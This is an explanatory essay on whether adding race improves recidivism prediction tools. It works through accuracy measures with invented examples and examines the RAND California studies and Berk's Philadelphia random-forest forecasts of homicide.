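# Does race improve the accuracy of recidivism prediction? The studies and the disputes over them

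## What would it mean for race to improve a prediction?

Recidivism is a return to crime after an arrest, a sentence or a release from prison. Judges, parole boards and probation officers in the United States constantly have to predict it, and many now use a risk assessment tool, a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a person into a score or a forecast. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson defines risk assessment as the actuarial measurement of some defined risk, usually the risk that the person will commit a crime. "Actuarial" means what it does in insurance. The tool's makers work out how often people with similar records reoffended, and that rate becomes the forecast for the next person with such a record.

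Today's recidivism prediction tools usually leave out the person's race, which early tools often included. Since the 1980s, criminologists and statisticians have tested whether adding race to a model's predictors (the facts it uses) makes its forecasts better, and they have interpreted the results differently. Some of the disagreement is about the data, but much of it arises because "better" has several meanings, and a forecast can improve in one sense without improving in the others.

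Nearly every tool predicts whether a person will be arrested, charged or convicted again within a fixed period, because these events leave a record of crime, though an imperfect one. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, report that such tools inform bail and pretrial detention decisions in more than 1,000 counties and sentencing decisions in at least 27 states. Parole boards also use them, as do officials who place prisoners or set the level of supervision on probation.

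Recidivism prediction tools use mostly facts that a clerk can look up. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail decisions, uses nine, including earlier convictions, earlier failures to appear in court and an earlier sentence to incarceration. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for users, lists the three outcomes the tool predicts: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime.

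Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people. An ordinary officer had 150 to 200 of them, so most got one perfunctory meeting a month. Officials wanted to identify the few who might kill someone and give them more attention. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) built a forecast from information the intake staff already had on file, including age, gender, race, prior record, current offense, neighborhood features and age at the first charge in adult court. A high score meant closer supervision and more services, whereas a high score on a bail tool can help put a person in jail. That difference matters when judging which mistakes are worse.

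### How race entered the tools, and left

Parole prediction began in the 1920s. In 1926 prisoners in Illinois murdered a deputy warden, and a search of the victim's office turned up letters about the sale of paroles. The governor appointed a commission to investigate the parole system, and one of its members was Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons to calculate the rate of parole violation in each category of 22 factors. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reprints the list. The factors include the type of offense and "social type" (hobo, gangster, farm boy), and the third is the nationality of the prisoner's father.

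Burgess then combined 21 factors into a score. A man got one point for each factor on which he belonged to a category with a lower-than-average violation rate. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points. Recent immigrants such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians had the lowest violation rates, and the Irish, British and Germans had the highest, contrary to what a nativist of the period would have expected. Burgess reported the number of Black prisoners at each prison but not their violation rate.

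Illinois began to use the system in 1932 and 1933. By then Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, had built another tool from the records of 3,000 young men paroled from the reformatory at Pontiac. It used "white marks" for favorable facts and "black marks" for unfavorable ones. Stevenson and Cox recount that being Black was a black mark, as was coming from a Black community or returning to one. California's first "base expectancy" score, a later parole tool, used only four factors: race, prior commitments, type of offense and number of escapes. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, notes that most early models included race, and that hardly anyone outside Illinois used such models before the 1970s.

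By the time other jurisdictions adopted them, the lists were shorter and consisted mostly of criminal history. The Salient Factor Score, which federal parole authorities used in the 1970s, had seven items, none of which was race: prior convictions, prior incarcerations, age at first commitment, whether the offense involved auto theft or checks, earlier parole revocations, drug history and employment. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the bail tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. But as Stevenson and Cox point out, many of the facts that remain in such tools are strongly correlated with race.

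This history does not show that race once made the forecasts more accurate, or that the tools lost accuracy when race was removed. A score that gives every item one point does not measure how much any single item contributes, a limitation that Gottfredson and Gottfredson, in *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, find in many of the older devices. Determining what race contributes requires a measure of accuracy and a comparison of two models, one with race and one without.

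### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that 1,000 people leave custody, 450 with many prior arrests and 550 with few. Over the next two years, the police rearrest 60% of those with many prior arrests (270 people) and 30% of those with few (165 people). The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is therefore 43.5%. A very simple tool predicts that everyone with many prior arrests will be rearrested and that no one else will.

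This tool is wrong about 345 people: 180 with many priors who are not rearrested and 165 with few priors who are. Its **error rate** is 34.5%. Whether that is good depends on the base rate, because someone with no tool could predict that nobody will be rearrested and be wrong about 435 people. Gottfredson and Gottfredson show that a tool can seem accurate and still do worse than such a forecast. If 20% of parolees fail, the forecast "no one fails" is right 80% of the time, so a tool with 78% accuracy does worse.

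For this reason researchers often report an **improvement over chance** instead of an error rate. One version, which Ohlin and Duncan proposed in 1949, is the percentage of errors that the tool removes compared with a forecast from the base rate alone. In the invented population that is 90 errors out of 435, or 21%. Loeber and Dishion's 1983 version, the "relative improvement over chance" or RIOC, defines chance differently. Someone who picked 450 people at random and forecast rearrest for them would be right about 50.7% of the time. Because the police go on to rearrest 435 people, the best possible forecast that names 450 would be right 98.5% of the time. The tool is right 65.5% of the time, so it covers 14.8 of the 47.8 points between chance and the best possible result, and its RIOC is 31%. The same tool on the same people therefore scores 65.5%, 21% or 31% depending on the measure, so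 readers need to check which measure each study reports before comparing studies.

All of these figures count every mistake equally, but officials seldom do. A **false positive** is a person forecast to reoffend who does not, and a **false negative** is a person forecast not to reoffend who does. In Philadelphia, the department's administrators told Berk and colleagues that failing to spot a future killer was about ten times as bad as wrongly suspecting someone. Of the 30,000 people whose records were used to build the model, only 322, about 1.1%, were charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. A forecast that nobody would be charged would have been right about 99% of the time but worthless, because all its errors would have been false negatives, the kind the administrators considered worse.

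The tool forecasts reoffending when a person's probability is above a cut-off. That cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which is a judgment that data cannot supply. If *p* is a person's probability of rearrest, it makes sense to forecast rearrest when *p* times the harm of a false negative exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false positive. The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, 33% if a false negative is twice as harmful, and about 9% at Philadelphia's ratio of ten to one.

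The **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool, which produces many ties because it has only two possible scores, has an AUC of 0.65. The US Department of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool.

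Measures such as the AUC depend much less on the base rate than some other measures do, so they are useful for comparing tools from different places. But the AUC can rise without changing any decisions. Gottfredson and Gottfredson write that an agency will learn more from a measure that depends on its particular population and decision rule.

### Why the test needs new people

Burgess calculated the 1.5% and 76% figures on the same 3,000 men whose records had determined the points, a weakness that none of these measures would reveal. Some patterns a model finds in its original sample will hold for other people and others are accidents of that sample, and one cannot tell which are which from the sample alone. The remedy is to fit the model on one set of people and measure its accuracy on another. Berk and colleagues had more than 66,000 cases, drew 30,000 at random to build the model and kept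 the rest to test it. Researchers with a few hundred cases have a harder choice, since every person they hold back for the test makes the model less reliable.

Adding a predictor to a regression makes it fit the data used to build it at least as well as before, even if the new predictor is a column of coin flips. Comparing models with and without race on the same people used to fit them is therefore biased toward the model with race.

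A predictor that works on new people from the same city may not work elsewhere. Gottfredson and Gottfredson give race as an example, since it may predict convictions in some large cities but not at all in suburbs or the countryside. Tools can also become less accurate over time, or the mix of prisoners can change, which is one reason to check them regularly. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examines both PATTERN's accuracy and its "racial and ethnic neutrality". The institute explains that the First Step Act of 2018 requires such a review every year.

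### Four questions about race

With the measures in hand, "does race improve the prediction?" splits into four questions, and writers on the subject easily slide from one to another:

1. Do reoffending rates differ by race?
2. Does race add accuracy once the model has the other predictors?
3. How much does a particular fitted model rely on race?
4. How much accuracy disappears if one drops race and also every predictor that correlates with it?

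To see how far apart the answers can lie, divide the 1,000 people into two racial groups of 500.

| | Many priors | Few priors | Rearrests | Group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 180 + 60 = 240 | 48% |
| Group B | 150 | 350 | 90 + 105 = 195 | 39% |

The rates of rearrest differ by nine points. Someone who knew nothing about a person except race would be right to give a member of group A the higher probability. But once the number of priors is known, race adds nothing whatever. A person with many priors has a 60% chance of rearrest in either group, and a person with few has a 30% chance in either group. The whole gap between 48% and 39% comes from the fact that more people in group A have long records. It follows that a difference in rates, however large and however well documented, cannot by itself show that race would improve a forecast. (The reverse can happen too.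 Two groups may have equal overall rates and still differ at every level of prior record, if the group with the longer records has fewer rearrests for a given record.)

Now change one thing. Among people with few priors, let the police rearrest 35% in group A and 28% in group B, and leave the 60% for people with many priors as it was. Race has become informative. A race-blind model, which does not have race as a predictor, gives everyone with few priors the same probability, 30.5%. A race-aware model replaces that figure with 35% for some and 28% for others, and these are the true rates. The value of the improvement depends on how one measures it:

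| | Race-blind | Race-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at a 50% cut-off | 348 | 348 |
| Errors at a 33% cut-off | 348 | 408 |
| Cost at a 33% cut-off, with each false negative counted twice | 516 | 506 |
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.658 |

At a 50% cut-off no forecast changes, because 28%, 30.5% and 35% are all below it. At a 33% cut-off the 200 people in group A with few priors move above it, and the model now forecasts rearrest for all of them. Seventy of those forecasts are correct and 130 are false positives. The number of errors rises, but the change is still a slight improvement for an agency that considers a false negative twice as bad as a false positive, because the weighted total of errors falls by about 2%. The AUC rises by 0.01.

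A researcher studying this population could truthfully report that race makes no difference, that it makes a tiny difference, or that it changes the forecast for a fifth of all people and two fifths of group A. The 130 people whom the race-aware model wrongly flags are also all in group A, which the AUC does not reflect.

How much a model relies on race is a separate question. A common measure is permutation importance, which leaves the fitted model unchanged, shuffles one predictor's values at random among the people, and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Suppose an analyst shuffles race in the changed population, at the 33% cut-off. Half of each group now carries the label "A". The model still forecasts rearrest for anyone with few priors and that label, so it now flags about 175 more people from group B and no longer flags about 100 from group A. On average, the total penalty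 for errors rises by 33, from 506 to 539. If the analyst instead removes race and refits the model, the penalty rises by only 10, to 516. The original model still uses the race labels, though shuffling has made many of them false, whereas the refitted model is fitted to predict as well as it can from priors. An importance score can therefore accurately describe how a given model works and still greatly exaggerate what an agency would lose by doing without race.

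The remaining loss comes from dropping every correlate of race, meaning every predictor whose distribution differs between racial groups. Prior record is one, since 60% of group A has many priors, compared with 30% of group B. *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (Harcourt, 2015) argues that criminal history has become a proxy for race, and *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie) separates the direct effects of using race in an algorithm from the proxy effects of using its correlates. At the extreme, a legislature with such concerns could forbid the correlates along with race. In the invented population, the tool would then have no predictors left. The best forecast at a 50% cut-off would be that nobody reoffends, errors would rise from 348 to 438, and the AUC would fall to 0.5.

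Leaving out race alone, at the same cut-off, adds no errors. The 90 extra errors come from leaving out the arrest record, so they do not measure how much race improves the prediction. Actual tools use more predictors than this one, and some correlate with race much more strongly than others, so the loss of accuracy depends on how strong the correlation must be before a predictor is removed.

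## What did Petersilia and Turner find in California?

In the mid-1980s Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner, researchers at the RAND institute in California, tried to predict rearrest without using any fact that correlates with race, and measured how much accuracy they lost. They were studying guidelines, the grids and point systems that give a judge or parole board the usual sentence or release date for a given crime and record. States were adopting guidelines to make sentencing and parole decisions more objective. But if the facts that add points are more common among Black offenders, a guideline can lengthen their sentences even if race is not one of its factors.

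The suspicion came from an earlier RAND study, *Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Petersilia, 1983), which used California court records for 1980 and a survey of about 1,400 male prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas. After a felony conviction, judges were more likely to send minority defendants to prison instead of jail, and gave them longer terms, even when Petersilia controlled for the other main influences on sentencing. Texas considered a prisoner's whole personal and economic background before granting parole, and minorities there served appreciably longer than their minimum terms. In Michigan, Black prisoners arrived with longer sentences than whites but served about the same time. Petersilia thought the reason might be Michigan's parole formula, which relied mainly on juvenile record, the violence of the crime and behavior in prison.

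White and minority prisoners in the survey had committed crimes at similar rates, so Petersilia suspected that some indicators of recidivism overlapped with race for reasons largely unrelated to reoffending. She advised officials to give signs of personal culpability more weight than education or family status until someone had tested the indicators.

In *Guideline-Based Justice*, Petersilia and Turner (1985) found that the signs of culpability were not racially neutral. Black offenders were more likely to have been on probation or parole when arrested, to have used a weapon and to have injured the victim. There were many such correlations, but they were small. None of the sentencing guidelines they examined used social status, yet the guidelines still produced racial disparity. Some guidelines also counted drug abuse, alcohol abuse and employment, and of these only employment worked against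 Black offenders. Petersilia and Turner concluded that guidelines did not overcome racial disparities and might even widen them.

### The people in the study

The data describe about 16,500 men whom courts in 17 large California counties convicted of felonies in 1980. *Granting Felons Probation*, a companion report by Petersilia, Turner and colleagues (1985), explains where the data came from. The state's Board of Prison Terms had recorded 235 facts about each man, including his race. RAND kept only the men convicted of six types of crime (robbery, assault, burglary, theft, forgery and drug offenses) for which the law allowed either prison or probation. The figure of 16,500 is a weighted count, because the board had records on only some of the probationers and RAND counted some of those men as several.

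These records could show which facts correlated with race, but they didn't cover what happened after sentencing. To predict recidivism, Petersilia and Turner used a much smaller group of 511 probationers and 511 prisoners. These are evidently the men studied in *Prison versus Probation in California* (Petersilia, Turner and Peterson, 1986), which compared the effects of the two sentences. All came from Los Angeles and Alameda counties. The researchers matched the two groups on county, type of crime and estimated chance of going to prison, so the study contains the most serious offenders on probation and the least serious ones in prison. The police rearrested 63% of the probationers and 72% of the prisoners within two years of their release into the community.

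Matching probably made recidivism harder to predict. Criminal records help to identify likely recidivists only when they differ from one man to another, and matching removed many of the men with very long or very short records. Among all the men from the two counties, prisoners averaged 4.4 prior adult convictions and probationers 2.4. In the matched samples, the averages were 3.7 and 3.2. The same facts might therefore have predicted recidivism better among convicted felons in general.

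### The test and its results

Petersilia and Turner first sorted the facts in the database by whether they correlated with race. They predicted rearrest from the uncorrelated facts alone, then added the correlated ones and measured how much the accuracy rose. They published the results again in 1987, in a chapter of Don Gottfredson and Michael Tonry's collection *Prediction and Classification*.

With the uncorrelated facts alone, accuracy was 3 to 9 percentage points better than chance. The correlated facts added another 5 to 12 points. Even with every fact in the database, the forecasts were seldom more than 20 points better than chance, and seldom right more than 70% of the time. (RAND's reports write "percent" for what appear to be percentage points. *Granting Felons Probation*, for example, treats a rise from 54% to 69% as an improvement of 15 percent.)

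The companion report defines "chance" as the RIOC does, by picking people at random, with as many picks as there are recidivists. At a rearrest rate of 65%, this method classifies about 54% of people correctly, while predicting that everyone will be rearrested is right 65% of the time. In the matched samples, predicting rearrest for everyone would be right for 63% of the probationers and 72% of the prisoners. A model with 70% accuracy would therefore do modestly better than that prediction for the probationers and slightly worse for the prisoners.

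A fair summary is that the correlates of race supplied roughly half or more of a small gain over chance, though this is not a measured share. The correlates supplied more than half if the low figures come from the same sample (5 of 8 points) or if the high figures do (12 of 21). But these are ranges across different samples, and the sample that gained least from the uncorrelated facts may not have gained least from the correlates. If a sample gained 9 points from the uncorrelated facts and 5 from the correlates, the correlates would have supplied only about a third of its gain.

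The 5 to 12 points also depend on the order in which the facts entered the model. When two facts overlap, the predictive power they share counts toward the one entered first. The facts uncorrelated with race entered first, so the 5 to 12 points measure only what the correlates added, which may be less than the correlates could have predicted by themselves.

These results don't show how much race itself adds to accuracy. The published summaries compare forecasts based on all the facts with forecasts based only on facts that don't correlate with race. They don't compare two models that differ only in race. Race was in the database, so the full model may have used it. If it did, the 5 to 12 points include the contribution of race along with those of parole status, employment and the other correlates.

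### Race as a predictor in the companion studies

*Granting Felons Probation* comes closer to answering this because its models did use race. Petersilia and colleagues followed 672 felony probationers, weighted to represent 1,672, in Los Angeles and Alameda counties for up to 40 months. They added information to the models in stages, roughly in order of the importance courts give it, and credited each stage only with what the earlier ones had not explained. They added race in the last stage, together with age, education and living arrangements. The table gives the percentage of men for whom each forecast was correct.

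| Information used | Rearrest | Reconviction | Reconviction for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 54 | 50 | 68 |
| Type of crime | 56 | 57 | 66 |
| Plus prior record, drug and alcohol abuse, income and similar facts | 67 | 63 | 71 |
| Plus the probation officer's report | 67 | 63 | 71 |
| Plus race, age, education and living arrangements | 69 | 64 | 71 |

Being Black was associated with a higher chance of rearrest, even after the researchers controlled for the other facts. But race and the other demographic facts together raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Race alone probably added less than that, because another of those facts, living with a wife or children, was associated with a lower chance of rearrest in every group of offenders. The researchers also tested the models on the same men whose records they had used to fit them, so the two-point gain may be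 an overestimate.

The result varied with the type of offender and the outcome. Among men convicted of drug offenses, demographic facts raised accuracy in predicting rearrest from 62% to 70%, but there were only 150 of these men even after weighting. Race did not matter for reconviction in the sample as a whole, and among drug offenders being Black was associated with a lower chance of a new conviction. Being Black was associated with a higher chance of a new violent conviction only among men whose original crime was violent. The model for predicting new violent convictions was poor, with an accuracy of 71%. Since 18% of the probationers were convicted of a new violent crime, predicting that none would be would have been right about 82% of the time.

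The closest thing to a direct test of race is in a footnote to the same report. Petersilia and colleagues wanted to identify men whom courts could safely put on probation, without using race. They took the probationers with the lowest estimated chance of imprisonment and built a model of reconviction from type of crime, criminal record, employment, drug history, living arrangements, education and age. They added race only after that model was complete, and it did not improve the predictions. This properly tests whether race adds predictive value, but only for reconviction among the less serious offenders, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

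Petersilia and colleagues also included race as a candidate predictor in the later regressions on the matched prisoners and probationers. They appear to have kept it in the main models of rearrest but not in those of new charges or convictions, so whether race looks useful may depend on which event counts as recidivism. None of these regressions compares a model's accuracy with and without race. Petersilia, Turner and Peterson (2006) deposited the study's data with a research archive as *Effects of Prison Versus Probation in California, 1980-1982*, so someone may still be able to make the comparison.

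### Can guidelines leave out the correlates of race?

In 1987 Petersilia and Turner concluded that guidelines could not omit factors correlated with race unless society was willing to be more lenient with serious offenders because many of them are Black. This claim is stronger than the accuracy figures can support, because it conflates two reasons for counting a fact against someone, which are that it shows the crime was worse and that it helps predict whether the person will offend again.

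*Granting Felons Probation* found that use of a weapon and injury to the victim, which make a crime more serious, strongly influenced who went to prison but did not significantly predict recidivism. A guideline that ignored them would treat serious crimes more leniently, but its forecasts would be almost as accurate. By contrast, men who had an income when they were arrested were less likely to be rearrested, so a tool that ignores income and employment probably loses some accuracy. But a robbery is just as serious if the robber has a job, so leaving out employment would not in itself favor serious offenders.

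The conclusion is most convincing for facts that serve both purposes. In the companion report, only prior convictions strongly predicted both imprisonment and recidivism. Even here the match was imperfect, since juvenile convictions very strongly predicted recidivism but had little apparent influence on sentences.

Sorting facts by whether they correlate with race is also a problem, because in a simple random sample of 16,500 people, a correlation of about 0.015 is enough to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Most of the correlations Petersilia and Turner found were small, and if they applied that test to the full database, some of the facts they removed may have had almost nothing to do with race. The loss of 5 to 12 points in accuracy came from dropping every correlate, so it does not show how much accuracy would fall if only the strongest were dropped.

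Later work supports the RAND researchers on the policy of removing all the correlates of race. In *Race, Gender, and Guidelines-Based Decision Making*, Gottfredson and Jarjoura (1996) argue that removing every variable associated with race or another suspect factor would make prediction too weak to be of practical use. But they do not think ignoring race and keeping everything else solves the problem, because the effects of race remain in the other variables. Statisticians have since proposed alternatives to simply keeping or omitting the correlates, which retain them but remove the effect of race.

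### Race and the decision to imprison

A later RAND study did compare a model's accuracy with and without race, but the model predicted sentencing decisions rather than recidivism. Klein, Turner and Petersilia (1988), in *Racial Equity in Sentencing*, studied 11,553 people convicted in California in 1980 of the same six types of crime. They used facts about the defendant, the crime and the handling of the case to predict, with about 80% accuracy, whether the court had chosen prison or probation. Adding race did not improve the accuracy. Race was also unrelated to the length of the prison terms.

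A predictor can fail to improve a model because the other variables already carry the same information. Klein and colleagues ruled this out by finding that race was unrelated to the sentence the model predicted. The same check matters for the earlier study of guidelines, because race can have small correlations with many single facts without being correlated with the total score. Some of those correlations may cancel out, and a fact that correlates with race may have little weight in the final decision.

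Klein, Petersilia and Turner (1990) published their analysis in *Science* as *Race and Imprisonment Decisions in California*. They controlled for the crime, the criminal record and demographic characteristics. Their results were more favorable to the courts than Petersilia's in 1983. They suggested that California's Determinate Sentencing Act might have made sentencing fairer, and contrasted their findings with those from the years before the act was in full effect.

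The outcome in both publications is a court decision. If judges sentence similar men alike, race will not help predict who goes to prison, but it may still help predict whom the police later arrest. In the California data, race did not improve the forecast of which men the courts imprisoned for their 1980 crimes, but among that year's felony probationers, Black men were more likely to be rearrested than white men with similar records.

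## What did Berk's forecasts of homicide show about race?

Twenty years after the RAND studies, researchers in Philadelphia had far more records and were trying to predict a much rarer event. In 2005 the city's probation and parole department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. The department's 52,000 clients made up over 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city in 2006, and 16% of the 406 people murdered there. Richard Berk, a statistician who joined the university in 2005, came to dominate the project, according to Trey Popp's profile in the *Penn Gazette*, the university's alumni magazine.

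Berk and colleagues gave their algorithm 21 facts about each person, including race, to forecast whether that person would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. They counted attempts because whether a shooting victim dies depends largely on where the bullet lands and how fast the ambulance arrives. They preferred charges to convictions because prosecutors often have to drop a case when witnesses fail to appear. But fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, so some people who were not charged may have killed someone.

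### How a random forest makes a forecast

Berk and his co-authors used a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is under 23 or has any gun convictions. To choose a question, the algorithm tries the possible dividing lines and picks the one that makes the two groups most uniform in outcome. It measures uniformity with the Gini index, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people in a group who were charged. The index is 0 if everyone in the group has the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if exactly half were charged.

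Suppose a group in the tree has 100 people, 20 of whom faced charges. Its index is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If 18 of those 20 are among the 40 youngest, splitting the group by age gives an index of 0.248 for the younger group and 0.032 for the older one. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.118, which is below 0.16, so the split is an improvement. The algorithm then splits each new group in the same way until further splits no longer help. The forecast for everyone in a final group is the outcome that most of its members had.

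A single tree is unreliable because a slightly different set of people can produce quite different splits. A forest has hundreds of trees, and the algorithm makes them differ in two ways. It grows each tree on a random sample of people, drawn with replacement, so some people appear more than once and about a third are left out. At each split, it also considers only a few randomly chosen predictors, perhaps three. It therefore considers race at many splits where a stronger predictor was not chosen.

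Each tree then predicts the outcomes of the people outside its own sample, and the majority prediction for each person is the forecast. These "out-of-bag" forecasts are a fair test because no tree makes a prediction about a person whose outcome was used to build it.

To build in the administrators' ten-to-one ratio, the researchers changed the proportion of charged people in the samples until the forest made about ten false positives for every false negative.

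### How well the forest did

These are the out-of-bag forecasts for the 30,000 people whose records the researchers used to build the model:

| | Forecast: no charge | Forecast: charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not charged | 27,914 | 1,764 | 29,678 |
| Charged | 185 | 137 | 322 |

The forest identified 137 of the 322 people charged, or 43%. It flagged 1,901 people, with about 13 false positives for every true positive. Among those flagged, 7.2% faced charges, nearly seven times the rate in the whole group (Berk and colleagues call the improvement eightfold). The results were similar in a separate test sample of 33,190 people, where the forest identified 147 of the 345 people charged, also 43%, with 2,193 false positives.

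Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, did far worse with the same predictors. It flagged only two people out of 30,000 and was right about one of them. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had tuned the forest to accept many false positives, while the regression's result is what one would expect from a 50% cut-off when hardly anyone's risk is that high. With a lower cut-off, the regression would have flagged more people and might have found more of the killers.

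The forest's ratio of ten false positives to each false negative compares numbers of errors, but the administrators had given a ratio of harms. If each missed case counts as much as ten false positives, the forest's errors add up to 3,614 (ten times 185, plus 1,764), while a forecast that nobody will face charges totals 3,220 (ten times 322). By the administrators' ratio, then, the forest did slightly worse than no forecast at all. This may not have troubled them, since they thought the extra services that a false positive received might be a good idea anyway. But it matters for judging race as a predictor, because a predictor that helps the forest find a few more of the people charged may also add too many false positives to be an improvement.

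### What happens when a predictor is shuffled

Nobody can read the role of race directly off a forest of several hundred trees. The researchers therefore measured permutation importance, which works as follows for age:

1. Take the out-of-bag forecasts and calculate the share of charged people whom the forest misses. It is 57%.
2. Shuffle the ages among all the people. Everyone keeps their own criminal record, race and neighborhood but gets the age of someone chosen at random.
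3. Run the altered records through the same trees. A tree that splits people at 23 still does so, but it now sorts them by a stranger's age.
4. Calculate the share of charged people whom the forest misses now. It is 69%.
5. Subtract. The difference of 12 percentage points is the importance of age.
6. Restore the true ages and repeat the procedure with the next predictor.

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) gives a formal definition of a predictor's importance that comes from Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests. Importance is the expected error after the predictor's true value *X* is replaced by *X′*, minus the expected error with *X*. Here *X′* has the same distribution as *X* but is independent of the outcome and of the other predictors. The definition makes clear that shuffling age breaks both its link to homicide and its links to the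 other predictors.

After age, the most important predictors were age at first contact with the adult courts (about 8 points) and number of prior gun convictions (about 6). Gender, prior violent convictions and total prior convictions came next, and race ranked seventh of the 21 predictors.

Berk and colleagues conclude that race improves the forecasts, "but not by much". They write that removing the information in the race variable increases forecasting error by 2%, without specifying which error they mean. The natural reading is that the figure is on the same scale as the one for age, so that the forest would miss 59% of the people charged instead of 57%. On that reading the predictors compare like this:

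| Shuffled predictor | Rise in error among those charged | Extra people missed, out of 322 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 12 points | 39 |
| Age at first adult court contact | 8 points | 26 |
| Prior gun convictions | 6 points | 19 |
| Race | 2 points | 6 |

Other readings are possible. If the number of missed cases rose by 2% of its former value, the forest would miss about four more people. If the error rate among all 30,000 people rose by two points, there would be 600 more errors, which hardly fits the description of a small increase. Popp supports the first reading by listing 2% for race and 12% for age side by side as increases in forecasting error. This is only modest support, though, because he mistakes the 1,764 false positives for the total number of people flagged.

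The two-point gain in the California study of felony probationers is not comparable to the two points in Philadelphia, because it came from race and three other facts together and applied to all the men. The Philadelphia figure, on the natural reading, applies only to the 1.1% of people who faced charges.

### Why the 2% is hard to interpret

Besides each person's race, the Philadelphia model used the number of Black residents in their zip code, the Black share of its population, its total population and its median household income. The criminologist Charles Loeffler told Popp that housing is so segregated that you can tell a good deal about a person's race from their address. Shuffling the race variable doesn't change the neighborhood data, so the model still has some information about race.

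One of these facts, the number of Black residents in a person's neighborhood, did affect the forecasts. Berk and colleagues set this number to the same value for everyone, left the other facts alone, and then varied it to see how the forecasts changed. Below about 20,000 Black residents, it made no difference. Between 20,000 and 50,000, the estimated chance of a homicide charge rose by a factor of about 1.25, and above 50,000 it levelled off. The *share* of Black residents, which they had expected to matter more, had no such effect. They could not explain the pattern, but suspected that the number of Black residents was a proxy for something else about the neighborhood, such as concentrated poverty.

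When two predictors carry some of the same information, shuffling them separately can make both look unimportant. Suppose the data listed race twice, in two identical columns. About half the splits on race would use each column. Shuffling either column would reduce accuracy only somewhat, because the other would still be correct. An analyst who looked at the two scores might conclude that race hardly mattered, even if the forecasts became much less accurate once both columns were removed.

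*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a standard dataset of wheat seeds. The task is to tell three types of wheat apart using seven measurements of the kernel, including its area, its perimeter, and its compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter. Compactness helps to distinguish the types when no other measurement is available, but its ordinary importance score was close to zero. The paper's remedy is to remove all the predictors that correlate strongly with the one of interest, then compare a random forest that includes that predictor with one that doesn't. This raised the scores for area and perimeter substantially and gave compactness a small positive score.

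The ordinary score suits an agency that plans to drop race but keep the zip code facts, because it does not credit race with information the zip codes already supply. If the agency plans to drop the zip code facts too, adding up the separate scores may badly understate the loss of accuracy. In Philadelphia, race scored 2 points with the zip code facts included, and its score without them is unknown.

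The other difficulty, which also arose with the invented population, is that shuffling race is not the same as refitting without it. In a note in *Algorithmic criminology*, Berk (2013) himself calls shuffling "very different" from dropping a predictor and growing the forest again. In Philadelphia, a new forest grown without race could have split people by neighborhood or criminal record where the old one split them by race, and so recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shuffling also gives the old forest combinations of race and neighborhood that were rare in the data used to grow it.

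For these reasons the loss from leaving out race alone was probably smaller than the shuffled figure, so fewer than six extra missed cases on the natural reading. The 2009 paper does not report a forest grown without race, which would have settled the matter. Even so, its authors treat the 2% as the price of doing without race, and write that the citizens of Philadelphia could choose to pay it for the sake of legitimacy. (The department did leave race out of the version it put into use in 2009.)

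In several public datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single predictor led to nearly the same accuracy as permuting it, which means shuffling its values. They explain that a permuted predictor becomes noise, which a forest has almost no reason to split on. That is true of a forest grown after the shuffling, but the Philadelphia forest had already chosen its splits on race before race was shuffled, so their result does not apply there.

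The table's scores for race and age are also hard to compare directly, because shuffling gives almost everyone a wrong age but leaves many people with the right race. About 65% of the Philadelphia population was Black, and the model apparently recorded race as white or not white, so more than half of all people would get their own label back. This alone makes race look weaker relative to age than it otherwise would.

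The net change is also small, at six people out of 322. It could be noticeably larger or smaller in another sample, or even after another random shuffle of the same sample, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report how shuffling race changed the number of false positives. If the usual ratio of about 13 false positives per person had held, losing those six people from the list would have removed about 77 false positives too. Counting one missed case as equal to ten false positives, the result would have been slightly better for the agency.

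The paper also doesn't divide the 1,764 false positives by race, so it doesn't show how much race affected the forecasts for the people the random forest flagged. But the researchers report that Black people had a higher forecast risk than others when the other predictors were held constant.

### Forecasting victims as well as killers

Later in 2009 Berk published a paper of his own, *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime*, about what role race should play in such forecasts, given that most of the perpetrators and victims were young Black men. He again studied people on probation or parole, but he defined failure more broadly, as either committing or being the victim of a homicide or attempted homicide. *Algorithmic criminology* explains that perpetrators and victims in this population often had the same profile, and that if an intervention prevented a killing, it did not matter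 which of the two the agency had reached.

Counting victims as "failures" makes sense for a program that offers protection and services. But if young Black men under supervision are more likely to be shot, race will help to predict failure even if it doesn't help to predict who shoots. A high score in this study is therefore not a forecast of recidivism in the ordinary sense.

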